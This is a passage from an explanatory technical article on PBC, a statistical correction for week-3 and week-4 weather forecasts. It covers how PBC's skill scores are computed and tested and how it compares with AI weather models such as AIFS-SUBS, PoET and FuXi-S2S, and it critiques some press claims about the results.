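If 34.5% is the true chance, the long-run Brier skill score for such weeks rises from 0.04 to 0.085. The original forecast correctly favored more rain than usual, but gave it too high a probability.

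The two corrections nearly agree here, but they would differ more if the same model had been confident of a drier week. With a starting probability of 0.95, Debias++ would add its usual 0.10 and cap the result at 1. Persistence++, with the same weights and other inputs, would give 0.82. The average would be 0.91.

Averaging helps most when the corrections disagree. If they give probabilities $a$ and $b$ and the outcome is $o$, then

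$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(a-o)^2+(b-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4} .$$

The squared error of the average is thus lower than the average of the two squared errors, unless $a$ and $b$ are equal. For 1 and 0.82, the difference is 0.0081. The average may still do worse than the better of the two corrections. Whether it does depends on how often they err in opposite directions, which only tests can show.

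Team LP's competition entry offers some outside support. The team blended rainfall probabilities calculated using hindcast thresholds with those calculated using observed thresholds. According to its presentation to ECMWF, the blend beat climatology over a larger share of the world than either set did alone.

### Training only on data available at the time

Guan and colleagues retrain PBC for each day's forecast, using only weather that forecasters could have fully observed by the issue date. For the forecast issued on 20 March 2025, the training data may include the week of 13–19 March but not the week of 14–20 March. A test on 2016 therefore uses no training data from 2017 or later, and the choice of window in Debias++ follows the same rule.

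Daily retraining also lets the correction adapt to changes in the forecast model. When ECMWF upgrades its model, the new version comes with its own hindcasts, and these enter the training record.

Live forecasting is a little harder than these tests because ERA5 data appear with a delay, so the most recent full week may not be available on the issue date. For this reason, the Chinese team CMAandFDU ran one of its AI models only from Monday's conditions, according to its presentation in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025). For PBC, the delay mainly affects the more recent of the two observed weeks in Persistence++.

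The PBC team described other problems it had during the competition in its questionnaire on ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble* page. It received ECMWF's forecasts late and had to make its own forecasts at weekends. It also could not reproduce the official evaluation data, and its version always differed "by a significant margin". The team therefore trained PBC on different weather data from those used to score it.

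Retraining doesn't cover the choices the team made once and kept, such as the three windows and the different treatment of precipitation. If results from the test years influenced these choices, the scores for those years would be slightly too high. Forecasts submitted before the weather happens, as in the competition, avoid this problem.

### Why a simple model suits scarce data

Weather records are large, but they contain few independent examples of a forecast for week 3 or 4. Twenty years contain only about 1,040 separate weeks, and the weather in neighbouring weeks is correlated. The signal is also weak. At this range, the squared error of ECMWF's debiased forecasts is at best about a tenth lower than that of climatology.

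When least squares fits $p$ weights to $n$ independent examples, the weights also fit some of the noise, which raises the expected squared error on new data by a fraction of about $p/n$. For Persistence++, which fits five weights to 1,040 weeks of data, the increase is about 0.5%. For a regression with 100 inputs in each grid cell, it would be about 10%, which is as large as the whole advantage over climatology. Debias++ adds even less error than Persistence++ because it estimates only one number for each threshold.

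Pressure has targets over both land and ocean, so Persistence++ fits weights for all of the grid's roughly 29,000 cells, about 580,000 weights for each lead time. But each group of five weights is fitted to its own 20 years of data, and errors in one cell's weights do not affect other cells.

PoET instead learns one set of about 27 million parameters for the whole globe, so every place contributes to the training. It can also use 85 forecast variables, according to the team's slides for ECMWF, whereas PBC uses only the model's forecasts of the variable it corrects. But in its questionnaire for ECMWF, the team names the relatively small set of hindcasts as PoET's main limitation and says that PoET needs more data and more tuning.

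Simplicity alone does not make a correction good, as team LP's results show. For temperature and pressure, its entry included a forecast corrected in the simplest possible way, by subtracting the model's average error at each grid cell over the last few weeks. It used four weeks of errors for temperature and three for pressure. The scores for December 2025 to February 2026, presented to ECMWF, were:

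| RPSS | Team LP, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | Team LP, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

The entry did much better than ECMWF's model for temperature and precipitation, but worse for pressure. This is probably because temperature errors persist from one week to the next, while an average of three weekly pressure errors is mostly noise. Debias++ avoids this by averaging over 20 years.

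### What each part adds

Guan and colleagues also scored Debias++ and Persistence++ separately, first on ECMWF's forecasts for 2016–2024. Each improved on the raw forecasts for every variable and lead time. The average of the two also beat ECMWF's routine debiasing in every case.

For temperature and pressure, the comparison with raw forecasts overstates the benefit of Persistence++. Persistence++ starts from the model's own thresholds for these variables, so part of its gain comes from routine debiasing. Debias++ does not have this advantage, and neither correction has it for precipitation.

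PoET's forecasts are a harder test, because the network has already removed much of the error. The team's slides for ECMWF give the RPSS for 2024 before any correction by PBC:

| | Raw ECMWF | PoET |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, week 3 | −0.076 | 0.189 |
| Temperature, week 4 | −0.098 | 0.167 |
| Pressure, week 3 | −0.090 | 0.098 |
| Pressure, week 4 | −0.117 | 0.066 |
| Precipitation, week 3 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
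| Precipitation, week 4 | 0.016 | 0.028 |

PoET had turned negative scores for temperature and pressure into clearly positive ones but had added little for precipitation. PBC improved all six scores, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the combination of Debias++, Persistence++ and the averaging. The gains were 5–7% for temperature, 15–24% for pressure and 70–96% for precipitation. Based on the scores in the table, these are increases of about 0.01 for temperature, 0.01 to 0.02 for pressure and 0.02 to 0.04 for precipitation. Precipitation still gained the most, but the variables differ less than the percentages suggest.

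PBC may have been at a disadvantage in this test. It learns PoET's typical errors from PoET's output for past years, but PoET had been trained on the hindcasts for 2004–2022. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so PoET's errors were probably smaller in that record than in 2024. Persistence++ would then have given PoET's forecasts too much weight.

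## Correcting ECMWF's physics-based model, 2016–2024

The longest test of PBC covers nine years of forecasts from ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble. Guan and colleagues compared the corrected forecasts with two baselines, the raw and debiased forecasts from the same ensemble. As in the test of ABC, the debiased forecasts are the fairer comparison.

### The test dates and the ensemble

The test weeks begin on every Monday and Friday from 2016 to 2024 except 29 February 2016, 939 dates in all. These weekdays follow from ECMWF's schedule, because until June 2023 the centre issued these forecasts only on Mondays and Thursdays. Week 3 begins 18 days after the issue date and week 4 a week later, so both begin on a Friday for Monday forecasts and on a Monday for Thursday forecasts.

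The ensemble also had only 51 members until June 2023, so about five-sixths of the test dates use an ensemble half the size of today's.

The nine-year test is fairly long for a machine-learning method at this range. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) tested ECMWF's AI model on five years of withheld data. They place this at the lower end for subseasonal forecasting, where tests typically cover around 20 years. A short test is risky because much of the skill comes from events that happen only a few times a year, such as active phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation and sudden warmings of the stratosphere.

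### The scores

PBC scored better than both baselines for all three variables in both weeks:

| | Raw ECMWF, RPSS | Debiased ECMWF, RPSS | PBC compared with debiased ECMWF | Grid cells improved over debiased ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | negative | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% higher | 91–92% |
| Pressure | negative | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% higher | 89–91% |
| Precipitation | 0.023 | near zero | clearly positive | 98% |

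PBC roughly tripled the raw score for precipitation, to about 0.07. The raw temperature and pressure forecasts were worse than climatology, and PBC made them better than climatology. Routine debiasing alone accounts for most of that improvement, since it raises the scores for both variables to 0.06 or more.

A fairly small bias can make a score negative. Suppose weekly temperatures follow a bell curve and an otherwise reliable model runs too cold by half a standard deviation. On average, it gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.60, 0.77 and 0.91 that the temperature will be below the four thresholds, instead of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. This lowers the RPSS by about 0.14, so a model that would otherwise score 0.09 scores −0.05. A model with a negative raw score can therefore still provide useful information.

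The gains over debiased ECMWF are smaller but more informative. If the larger percentage gains are for week 4, PBC added about 0.026 to the temperature score in each week and slightly less than 0.02 to the pressure score. The week 4 percentages would then be larger only because the baseline score is lower that week.

For a reliable forecast that favours the warmest fifth, going from 0.07 to 0.096 would mean raising that fifth's probability from about 33% to about 36%.

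### Earlier versions of the figures

The April 2026 preprint gave slightly higher upper figures, 38% for temperature and 33% for pressure. Guan and colleagues had calculated an RPSS for each date and averaged the results, but in the revised version they pool the errors of all dates before taking the ratio, which probably explains the difference. The shares of improved grid cells did not change.

The results in the team's workshop paper, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, differ more. Its abstract reports gains over ECMWF's model of 70–80% for precipitation and more than 200% for temperature and pressure. A 70–80% gain on a score of 0.023 would give about 0.04, well short of the later 0.07. The abstract gives no baseline scores, so the method, the test years or the baseline may have changed in between.

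The 200% figure is hard to interpret if the baseline was negative, as it was in the later versions. Rises from −0.05 to 0.06 and from −0.005 to 0.006 both equal 220% of the baseline's size, though the first is ten times larger. The later versions avoid this problem by describing a change from negative to positive skill.

### How certain the gains are

The 939 dates contain much less information than 939 independent dates would, because consecutive test weeks overlap and weather patterns can last for several weeks. A test week that starts on a Monday shares three days with the one that starts that Friday, which shares four days with the one that starts the following Monday.

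In the preprint, Guan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single dates as if they were independent. This tends to make the intervals too narrow. In the revised version, they test the gains with a stationary block bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw runs of consecutive dates at random, with varying lengths, until the sample again has 939 dates. Neighbouring dates mostly stay together, which preserves the correlation between them.
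2. Score PBC and the baseline on this same sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Use the spread of the differences to judge whether chance could plausibly explain the gain. A gain counts as significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Correlation between dates can greatly increase the uncertainty. If the correlation were 0.5 between neighbouring dates and halved with each further step, 939 dates would provide only as much information as about 313 independent ones, and the uncertainty would be 1.7 times as large as if all the dates were independent. Scoring both forecasts on the same dates reduces the uncertainty, because a week that was hard to predict lowers both scores and its effect partly cancels out in the difference.

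### Seasons and regions

PBC improved on both baselines in every season, with 232 to 237 test dates per season, and in every world region that Guan and colleagues scored separately. The regional results are less certain because scores for smaller areas are noisier. Guan and colleagues therefore distinguish regions where the gain is significant against both baselines from those where it is significant against only one.

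The shares of improved grid cells are well above the roughly 50% expected by chance if PBC made no difference. But a cell counts as improved however small the gain, even if its score rises only from −0.05 to −0.01 and climatology would still have been the better forecast there. For pressure, about one cell in ten got worse, or around 3,000 of the grid's 29,000.

A positive global score can hide such places. Schloer and colleagues found that ECMWF's AI model beat climatology over most of the globe in week 3 but did worse than climatology for temperature in parts of the deep tropics and for precipitation over scattered land areas. Someone who plans to use PBC in one country should look at its past scores for that country, because the global average could overstate or understate its skill there.

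Guan and colleagues also mapped the average error in the probabilities forecast for each quintile. For temperature and precipitation, PBC reduced this bias more than routine debiasing did. For pressure, they report only a substantial reduction compared with the raw forecasts. This is consistent with the scores, where PBC's improvement over debiased ECMWF was smallest for pressure.

### Why precipitation gained most

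Routine debiasing lowered the score of the raw precipitation forecasts from 0.023 to near zero, which left room for improvement.

One is noise from the limited size of the ensemble. An unbiased ensemble that contains no information about the coming week does not score exactly zero, because its probabilities vary at random around climatology. With $M$ members, its expected score is

$$\text{RPSS} = -\frac{1}{M} ,$$

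or about −0.02 for 51 members and −0.01 for 101. A score near zero can therefore mean that the ensemble contains a weak signal, but that noise cancels out its benefit.

Persistence++ can recover some of this benefit by giving the model's forecast a weight below 1. If signal and noise each equal 0.02, halving the forecast's departures from climatology raises the score from 0 to 0.01. This is useful but far from 0.07, so noise reduction can explain only a small part of the gain.

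The other reason is that, in dry places, the scoring rule lets a forecast score better without any information about the coming weather. Suppose that 30% of weeks at some place and time of year have no rain. The 20th percentile is then zero. A week falls in the lowest bin only if its total is below that threshold, which is impossible, so the bin is always empty. Climatology still gives it a 20% chance every week.

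Where only the first of the four precipitation thresholds is zero, no week can fall in the lowest bin. A forecast that moves that bin's 20% to the next bin and otherwise copies climatology has an average ranked probability score (RPS) of 0.64, against 0.68 for climatology (lower is better). Its ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is about 0.06. If 50% of weeks are dry, the first two thresholds are both zero, and moving the 40% from the two lowest bins to the third gives an RPSS of 0.33. Guan and colleagues exclude a place only if all four thresholds are zero, so places like these still count towards the score.

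PBC can learn this pattern from past outcomes. Raw ECMWF gets it right automatically, because no ensemble member can have less than zero rain. Debiased ECMWF may miss it, because its thresholds come from the model, which may produce drizzle in weeks that are dry in ERA5. This could be one reason the raw precipitation forecasts scored better than the debiased ones.

Dry places can't account for all of PBC's gain, since 98% of the scored cells improved, but they may contribute disproportionately to the global average. Schloer and colleagues similarly warn that several regions with significant precipitation gains in their own results get very little rain, which can inflate relative scores. A separate score for places where all four thresholds are above zero would show how much of PBC's gain comes from better forecasts of rain.

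### Whether PBC was the first to beat climatology

Some of the paper's own baselines already beat climatology. Debiased ECMWF had positive skill for temperature and pressure in weeks 3 and 4, and raw ECMWF had slightly positive skill for precipitation. Talib and colleagues had also found that ECMWF's and Canada's models consistently beat climatology in 2024–2025. These results contradict Winn's statement in MIT's announcement that the new forecasts "for the first time beat climatologic averages between two and six weeks".

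Results from outside the team go further. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, used ECMWF's model as the benchmark for an AI model of their own. They scored 102 forecasts from December 2023 to November 2025, using thresholds from the model's hindcasts. ECMWF's model beat climatology for all three variables in every week from 3 to 6:

| RPSS of ECMWF's model, adjusted for ensemble size | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
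|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, without the warming trend | 0.092 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Pressure | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Precipitation | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those in the PBC test. Dong and Mengaldo count week 3 from 15 days after the start of the forecast, three days earlier than in the PBC test, which makes it easier to predict. They also excluded places with so little rain that the precipitation thresholds coincide. Their version of the RPSS removes the penalty for a limited number of members, which raises the score by about 0.01 for an ensemble of 101. Without this adjustment, precipitation would score around zero or slightly below in weeks 5 and 6, but all the other scores would stay positive.

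The announcement also claims too wide a range, because the PBC test stops at week 4.

In a new result, one method had positive skill for all three variables in both weeks, averaged over nine years. In the same test, debiased ECMWF had positive skill in both weeks only for temperature and pressure. Consistent skill is still unusual at this range. After two seasons of its forecasting competition, ECMWF wrote in its newsletter that beating climatology three to four weeks ahead "remains challenging".

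### Strengths and limits of a retrospective test

PBC is trained only on data from before each forecast, which is stricter than the usual practice of withholding a block of years. Schloer and colleagues, for example, withheld 2007–2011 but trained their model on the years before and after. They point out that such a model may pick up information about the climate and its trend from both sides of the test period.

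The team's design choices may still have been influenced by results from the test years, because the US test of ABC covered 2018–2021, almost half of the period used here. Any resulting advantage is probably small, since PBC has few settings to tune and the new test covers the whole world.

Another limit is that PBC is both trained and scored on ERA5 data. A constant error in ERA5 does little harm. If ERA5 is always 10% too wet at some place, its thresholds there are also 10% too high, and each week still falls in the right fifth. Errors that vary with the weather are more of a problem. If ERA5 misses much of the rain from small thunderstorms, PBC could learn to predict ERA5's low rainfall totals for stormy weeks, which would improve its score without making its forecasts more useful to a farmer.

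Debiased ECMWF is less able to do this because its correction uses only the model's hindcasts. Scoring the forecasts against rain gauges and weather stations would show how much of the gain holds for measured weather.

The warming trend could similarly account for some of PBC's gain for temperature. Suppose that warming has changed the frequencies of the five fifths, from coldest to warmest, to 15%, 17%, 19%, 22% and 27%. A forecast that gave these probabilities every week would have an RPSS of about 0.027 without predicting anything about a particular week. That is about as much as PBC added to debiased ECMWF's temperature score.

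Debiased ECMWF also benefits from the warming trend, so the trend does not necessarily explain PBC's gain. Debiased ECMWF's ensemble starts from today's warmer conditions, while its thresholds come from hindcasts for the past 20 years. PBC could represent the trend more accurately, since it learns from how often warm weeks have occurred. Dong and Mengaldo removed a linear trend from both forecasts and observations before scoring temperature, and ECMWF's model still beat climatology. The same test on PBC would separate its skill in predicting individual weeks from its skill in tracking a warming climate.

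## AI weather models with and without the correction

PBC needs a model's current and past forecasts, and an AI model can supply both. Guan and colleagues applied PBC to AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model for this range, and to PoET, the neural network that corrects ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also compared their corrected ECMWF forecasts with forecasts from FuXi-S2S, an AI model from China. Unlike PoET, AIFS-SUBS and FuXi-S2S are end-to-end models, which calculate future weather from the observed state of the atmosphere without using a physics-based model.

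### How AIFS-SUBS makes a six-week forecast

AIFS-SUBS starts from two global snapshots of the atmosphere, one for today and one for the same time yesterday. A neural network with about 230 million parameters calculates how the atmosphere will change over the next 24 hours. Adding that change to today's state gives tomorrow's, and the model repeats the calculation from there. Schloer and colleagues write one step as

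$$\hat{x}_i(t+24\,\text{h}) = x(t) + f\big(x(t),\, x(t-24\,\text{h}),\, z_i\big) .$$

Here $f$ is the network and $x$ is the state of the atmosphere on a grid of about 1°, including wind and temperature at 18 levels and conditions at the surface. The network also calculates precipitation at every step but does not use it as input to the next one.

The term $z_i$ is a set of random numbers, drawn separately for each ensemble member and fed into every layer of the network's central part. A hundred runs from the same starting state therefore give a hundred different forecasts. In ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the differences come from perturbing the starting states and the physics.

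During training, the network has to learn how far apart the members should be. ECMWF trains it on groups of four members with a score very close to the fair continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{fCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j| .$$

The first term is the members' average distance from the observation $y$, and the second lowers the score as the members' average distance from each other increases. Lower scores are better. Suppose the observed temperature is 5 °C. Four members that all forecast 7 °C score 2. Members at 2, 4, 6 and 8 °C are also wrong by 2 °C on average, but they score 0.33. Over many cases, an ensemble scores best when its members look like draws from the same distribution as the real weather. A network trained on squared error would do best by forecasting the average of all possible outcomes, which several weeks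 ahead is a smooth map without storms.

ECMWF trained AIFS-SUBS on ERA5 data for 1979–2006 and 2012–2024. The network first learned to predict a single day, which took about four days on 16 graphics processors, and then trained on three-day forecasts. Training on longer forecasts did not improve it. AIFS-SUBS therefore never trains on a forecast for week 3 or 4, and its skill there depends on how accurate its daily steps remain when run in sequence. Schloer and colleagues explain that training through dozens of steps takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable, and that the signal at this range is weak.

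Step length matters because each step adds some error. ECMWF's medium-range AI model advances six hours at a time, so it would take 168 steps to cover 42 days (ECMWF's own accounts give about 240). AIFS-SUBS takes 42 one-day steps, but it represents the atmosphere at only one time of day, so it cannot follow the daily cycle of heating and cooling.

Medium-range AI models can make large errors when run for longer than intended. Schloer and colleagues found strong biases when they ran ECMWF's medium-range model into weeks 3 and 4. Team Fahamu, from a regional climate centre in Kenya, entered an earlier version of that model in the AI Weather Quest. According to the team's presentation in ECMWF's autumn webinar, its precipitation forecasts for week 3 had an RPSS between −1.00 and −1.45 in all ten scored weeks, so their squared error was at least twice that of climatology. Its pressure forecasts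 beat climatology in eight of the ten weeks. The model therefore had some skill in predicting large-scale weather, but its rainfall probabilities were unusable without correction.

The other main change was to add levels in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, because disturbances there can affect the surface for weeks. The extra levels improved scores for the lower and middle atmosphere by 1–2% in the northern winter, but made little difference to them in other seasons and regions.

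### AIFS-SUBS and ECMWF's physics-based model

Schloer and colleagues compared the two models on the withheld years 2007–2011, with ten members each and five start dates a month. In the northern hemisphere, the models had about equal probabilistic skill for most variables from week 2 onwards. In the tropics, AIFS-SUBS was better near the surface and in the lower atmosphere in weeks 1 and 2. After that the two were about equal, except that AIFS-SUBS was clearly worse for temperature in weeks 5 and 6. AIFS-SUBS generally had smaller biases, by more than 5% for most tropical variables.

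The largest gain was in tropical rain. AIFS-SUBS gave useful forecasts of the cloud and rain pattern of the Madden–Julian oscillation for 33 days, against 25 for the physics-based model. Schloer and colleagues caution that five years contain few independent episodes. The same caution applies to their most striking example, the sudden warming of the stratosphere in January 2009. In forecasts started on 13 January, half of the AIFS-SUBS members predicted that the winds around the pole would reverse, and none of the physics-based members did.

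In real-time forecasts made over 29 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026, AIFS-SUBS was slightly better than the physics-based model in weeks 3 and 4 of the forecasts, averaged over the three variables. The physics-based model was better for temperature, the two were level for pressure, and AIFS-SUBS was significantly better for precipitation in week 3.

Ensemble size could explain AIFS-SUBS's narrow overall lead. It had 200 members in this comparison, while Schloer and colleagues list 51 for the physics-based model. Sampling noise lowers the RPSS by about $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of members, so it would lower the score by 0.005 for AIFS-SUBS and 0.02 for the physics-based model. Users still benefit from the larger ensemble, but the lead does not mean that the individual AI runs were better.

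Large ensembles are practical because one AIFS-SUBS run uses about 200 times less energy than a run of the physics-based model. Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid and from having 18 vertical levels instead of 137. Schloer and colleagues suggest real-time ensembles of about 1,000 members.

On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced that it had started running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time. It publishes the forecast charts and has released the model's weights. One of the first charts, for Christmas week, showed a tendency towards mild weather in most of Europe, about 1 °C above normal. ECMWF said the chart showed a shift in likelihood, not a precise forecast.

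AIFS-SUBS roughly matches the best dynamical model, which does not fit Winn's statement in MIT's announcement of PBC that AI models are "even worse than dynamical models" at longer ranges. The statement is true of some medium-range models run beyond that range, such as Fahamu's.

### PBC applied to AIFS-SUBS

For the test of PBC, AIFS-SUBS produced a 100-member forecast on every odd date in 2025 except the 31st of any month, 179 forecasts in all. It also produced ten-member hindcasts for the same calendar dates in the previous 20 years. Guan and colleagues took the baseline's quintile thresholds from these hindcasts, so the baseline already had the routine correction. The training data for AIFS-SUBS stopped at the end of 2024 and so did not include the test year.

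PBC improved all six scores and doubled their average from 0.03 to about 0.06. It tripled the scores for temperature in week 4 and precipitation in week 3, and doubled the score for pressure in week 4.

AIFS-SUBS's starting score of 0.03 is low compared with the scores of ECMWF's physics-based model in 2016–2024. But scores vary considerably from year to year, and the physics-based model's six scores also averaged 0.03 in the winter of 2025–26, according to figures that team LP presented in ECMWF's winter webinar. The low starting score therefore doesn't show that AIFS-SUBS was much worse. It does make the percentage gain larger, because the same increase in score is a bigger percentage of a low score.

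Reducing sampling noise explains only a small part of the improvement. With 100 members, sampling noise lowers the RPSS by about 0.01. Each set of thresholds comes from only 200 hindcast values, and the resulting noise lowers the score by about another 0.005. Without noise from either source, the model would have scored about 0.045, but PBC cannot remove the noise without also weakening the signal. If the probabilities were otherwise reliable, the best weight on the forecast would raise the score from 0.03 to only about 0.034. Most of the gain must therefore come from correcting systematic errors or from the other information that PBC uses, such as the frequency of warm weeks in recent years.

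However, ECMWF had trained AIFS-SUBS on all but five (2007–2011) of the 20 hindcast years that PBC learns from, 2005–2024. As with PoET, the model's errors may therefore be smaller in the hindcasts than in new forecasts. The effect is probably weaker here, because AIFS-SUBS was trained on forecasts of one to three days, not on weekly averages a month ahead. Fitting PBC only to the five withheld years would avoid the problem but leave a quarter as much data.

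The test used the version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5. The version that ECMWF now runs in real time was also trained on the centre's operational analyses, which are its best estimates of the current weather. Measuring how much PBC improves that version would require hindcasts from it and a new fit of PBC.

### Where "doubled accuracy" comes from

Guan and colleagues write in their abstract that PBC doubles the skill of ECMWF's AI model. For the physics-based model, they report the share of places where forecasts improved. But Winn announced that PBC doubled accuracy "when applied to a gold-standard forecasting model". Guan and colleagues use "gold standard" for the physics-based model, so a reader who knows the paper would wrongly take the doubling to refer to that model.

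For the physics-based model, PBC raised the debiased scores by at most 38% for temperature and 33% for pressure. The average of all six scores, including those for precipitation, rose by roughly two-thirds, from about 0.06 to between 0.09 and 0.10. The improvement over the raw forecasts isn't a doubling either, because most of their scores were below zero.

Microsoft states on its project page that MicroDuet, the team's competition entry, "doubles the predictive skill of operationally debiased ECMWF". Winn's sentence also mentions the competition, so this may instead be the source of the claim. If so, the model is the right one, but PBC alone did not achieve the doubling, because MicroDuet also uses PoET.

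### PoET

PoET, short for Post-processing Ensembles with Transformers, corrects each member of the physics-based ensemble while taking the other members into account. If the members are too similar, it can move them apart. It produces a new ensemble of weekly maps, and forecasters calculate probabilities by counting members as usual. The network can handle ensembles of different sizes, so the team trained it on ten-member hindcasts and then applied it to 100-member forecasts.

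The main version of PoET predicts many variables together, including wind and humidity, which helps keep them consistent. For precipitation, the team used a separate version that predicts nothing else, because it did better on the 2023 hindcasts. The rainfall and temperature maps therefore come from different networks, and a warm ensemble member in one does not necessarily correspond to a dry member in the other.

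PBC's percentage gain on PoET was smallest for temperature, at 5–7%, partly because PoET's temperature scores for 2024 were already high. Those scores were about twice the debiased ECMWF model's scores over 2016–2024, but this comparison makes PoET look better than it should, because 2024 was the warmest year on record and any forecast that favoured warm weeks almost everywhere would have done well. A test over several years would better show what each method contributes.

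### FuXi-S2S

FuXi-S2S forecasts daily average weather around the world up to 42 days ahead. Its developers found that it outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model at this range, so it was a natural comparison for the corrected ECMWF forecasts.

Guan and colleagues compared the two over 2017–2021, with 51 members in each ensemble. The corrected ECMWF forecasts had the higher RPSS for every variable in both weeks. They were better in 99–100% of grid cells for temperature, 97–99% for precipitation and 96–100% for pressure.

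The two models were not tested on the same weeks. The ECMWF target weeks began on Mondays and Fridays, while those of FuXi-S2S began on Tuesdays and Fridays in 2017, on Wednesdays and Saturdays in 2018, and on other days after that. ECMWF had 522 target dates and FuXi-S2S had 514. The mismatch makes the comparison less precise because some weeks are harder to forecast than others. It is unlikely to explain the result, since both sets are spread over the same five years and most of the weeks overlap.

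A more serious limitation is that only the physics-based model received PBC. FuXi-S2S received the equivalent of routine debiasing, with thresholds from its own hindcasts. The comparison therefore shows that a corrected physics-based model can beat an AI model without the same correction, but it doesn't show which model is the better starting point. Applying PBC to both would answer that question.

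In the real-time comparison by Schloer and colleagues, FuXi-S2S had the highest average precipitation score in both weeks, ahead of AIFS-SUBS and the physics-based model, but it scored lower than both for pressure.

### Other AI models at this range

Several studies from 2026 support the view that AI models have caught up with dynamical models at this range without clearly overtaking them.

Scientists at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology and ECMWF tested two medium-range models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, in *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026). They found "surprisingly good skill" over a 38-year period and a separate period of two and a half years. At shorter lead times, the AI models were generally as good as the average of a physics-based ensemble. At longer lead times, they were only comparable to its individual members, which is a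 lower standard because averaging many runs removes unpredictable details.

*Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Peings, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looked at the North Pacific from October to March. It compared ECMWF's model with SFNO-HENS, an AI model from Nvidia, and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network. From week 3 onwards, SFNO-HENS and NeuralGCM were about as skilful as ECMWF's model at predicting large-scale weather patterns and the Madden–Julian oscillation. All three models had low overall skill outside the tropics.

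About 1.3% of the SFNO-HENS runs became unstable, some with temperatures below absolute zero, and Peings and colleagues discarded them. Such failures are easy to spot, but PBC cannot fix them because it corrects only recurring errors. Most of the 2004–2023 test period overlapped with the models' training data. Peings and colleagues considered this acceptable because the starting state has little influence after three weeks.

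AI models seem to improve relative to physics-based models as the lead time grows. Dong and Mengaldo compared a single forecast from their AI model with the average of ECMWF's 101 members, by how well each followed the ups and downs of the observed weather. ECMWF did better in week 3. The AI model matched or beat it from week 4 for temperature and from week 5 for pressure, and was significantly better for temperature by weeks 5 and 6. ECMWF stayed ahead for precipitation, but its lead narrowed. In ECMWF's autumn webinar, the developers of FuXi-S2S similarly reported that adding the physics-based forecast to their AI ensemble helped in week 3, but that the AI ensemble did better alone in week 4.

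### Correcting forecasts or building better models

Talib and colleagues found that in real-time forecasts during the first six months of the AI Weather Quest, the best corrected version of ECMWF's model significantly outperformed the original for every variable, while the best purely AI model did so only for precipitation. Schloer and colleagues acknowledge that correction also has a technical advantage, because a method built for one task can train directly on the desired result, such as quintile probabilities in week 4, while a weather model trains on the next day or two and improves at longer ranges only indirectly.

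The correction takes little computing power compared with running an ensemble, and it works on any model with a record of past forecasts. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage for forecasting centres with few resources, though someone still has to run the underlying model. PBC cannot add information that its inputs lack, so where a model's forecasts are useless, the regression will rely mostly on climatology and recent weather.

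Every new version of a model needs new hindcasts to supply the past record. The AIFS-SUBS test used 200 hindcast runs for each start date, twice as many as the forecast itself. Team Fahamu paid about $0.92 per run for a rented graphics processor. At that price, one date's hindcasts would cost about $180, which is cheap for a forecasting centre but adds up over a year of start dates. The FuXi-S2S team's standard AI entry forecasts the quintiles directly and needs no hindcasts, which makes it easier to update, though the team described its skill as relatively limited.

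PBC's output is also narrower than a weather model's. It gives the chance of each quintile separately for each variable and place. Suppose two neighbouring river basins each have a 30% chance of a very wet week. The chance that both will be very wet could be anything from 0 to 30%, and PBC does not provide it. With an ensemble of full weather maps, a forecaster can count the members in which both basins are very wet. A forecaster could adjust the members to match PBC's probabilities, but the relationships between places would still have to come from the original model.

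Full weather maps also allow forecasts of events that nobody chose in advance. Schloer and colleagues, for instance, counted tropical storms in AIFS-SUBS and found that their number rose and fell with the Madden–Julian oscillation much as it does in observations. PBC could correct the probability of a given number of storms, but only if a weather model had simulated them.

End-to-end models still have clear room for improvement. AIFS-SUBS simulates only the atmosphere, although the ocean and land supply much of the predictability at this range. ECMWF has built a prototype, AIFS Marine, that forecasts the atmosphere together with waves, sea ice and the surface ocean (ECMWF, *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS*, 2026). Schloer and colleagues expect linking the atmosphere to these other components to help most with surface weather over land and in the tropics, where AIFS-SUBS is weakest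 for temperature.

The two approaches can be used together. In their conference abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, members of the PBC team call models like FuXi-S2S a strong alternative to dynamical models but consider post-processing critical for getting the most skill from them. After the first year of its competition, ECMWF also pointed to the value of post-processing and of combining different models.

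### Whether better models would leave less to correct

PBC's gains on different inputs give a first indication. The table shows averages over the three variables and two weeks, with the ECMWF and PoET figures estimated from the reported scores and percentages:

| Input to PBC | Test years | Average RPSS before PBC | Gain from PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased ECMWF | 2016–2024 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| AIFS-SUBS | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
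| PoET | 2024 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The gain was smallest for PoET, which had already learned to correct errors from past observations. This agrees with the US test of ABC, in which weaker models gained more. The comparison is rough because the test years differ, but forecasts that are already well corrected do seem to gain less from PBC.

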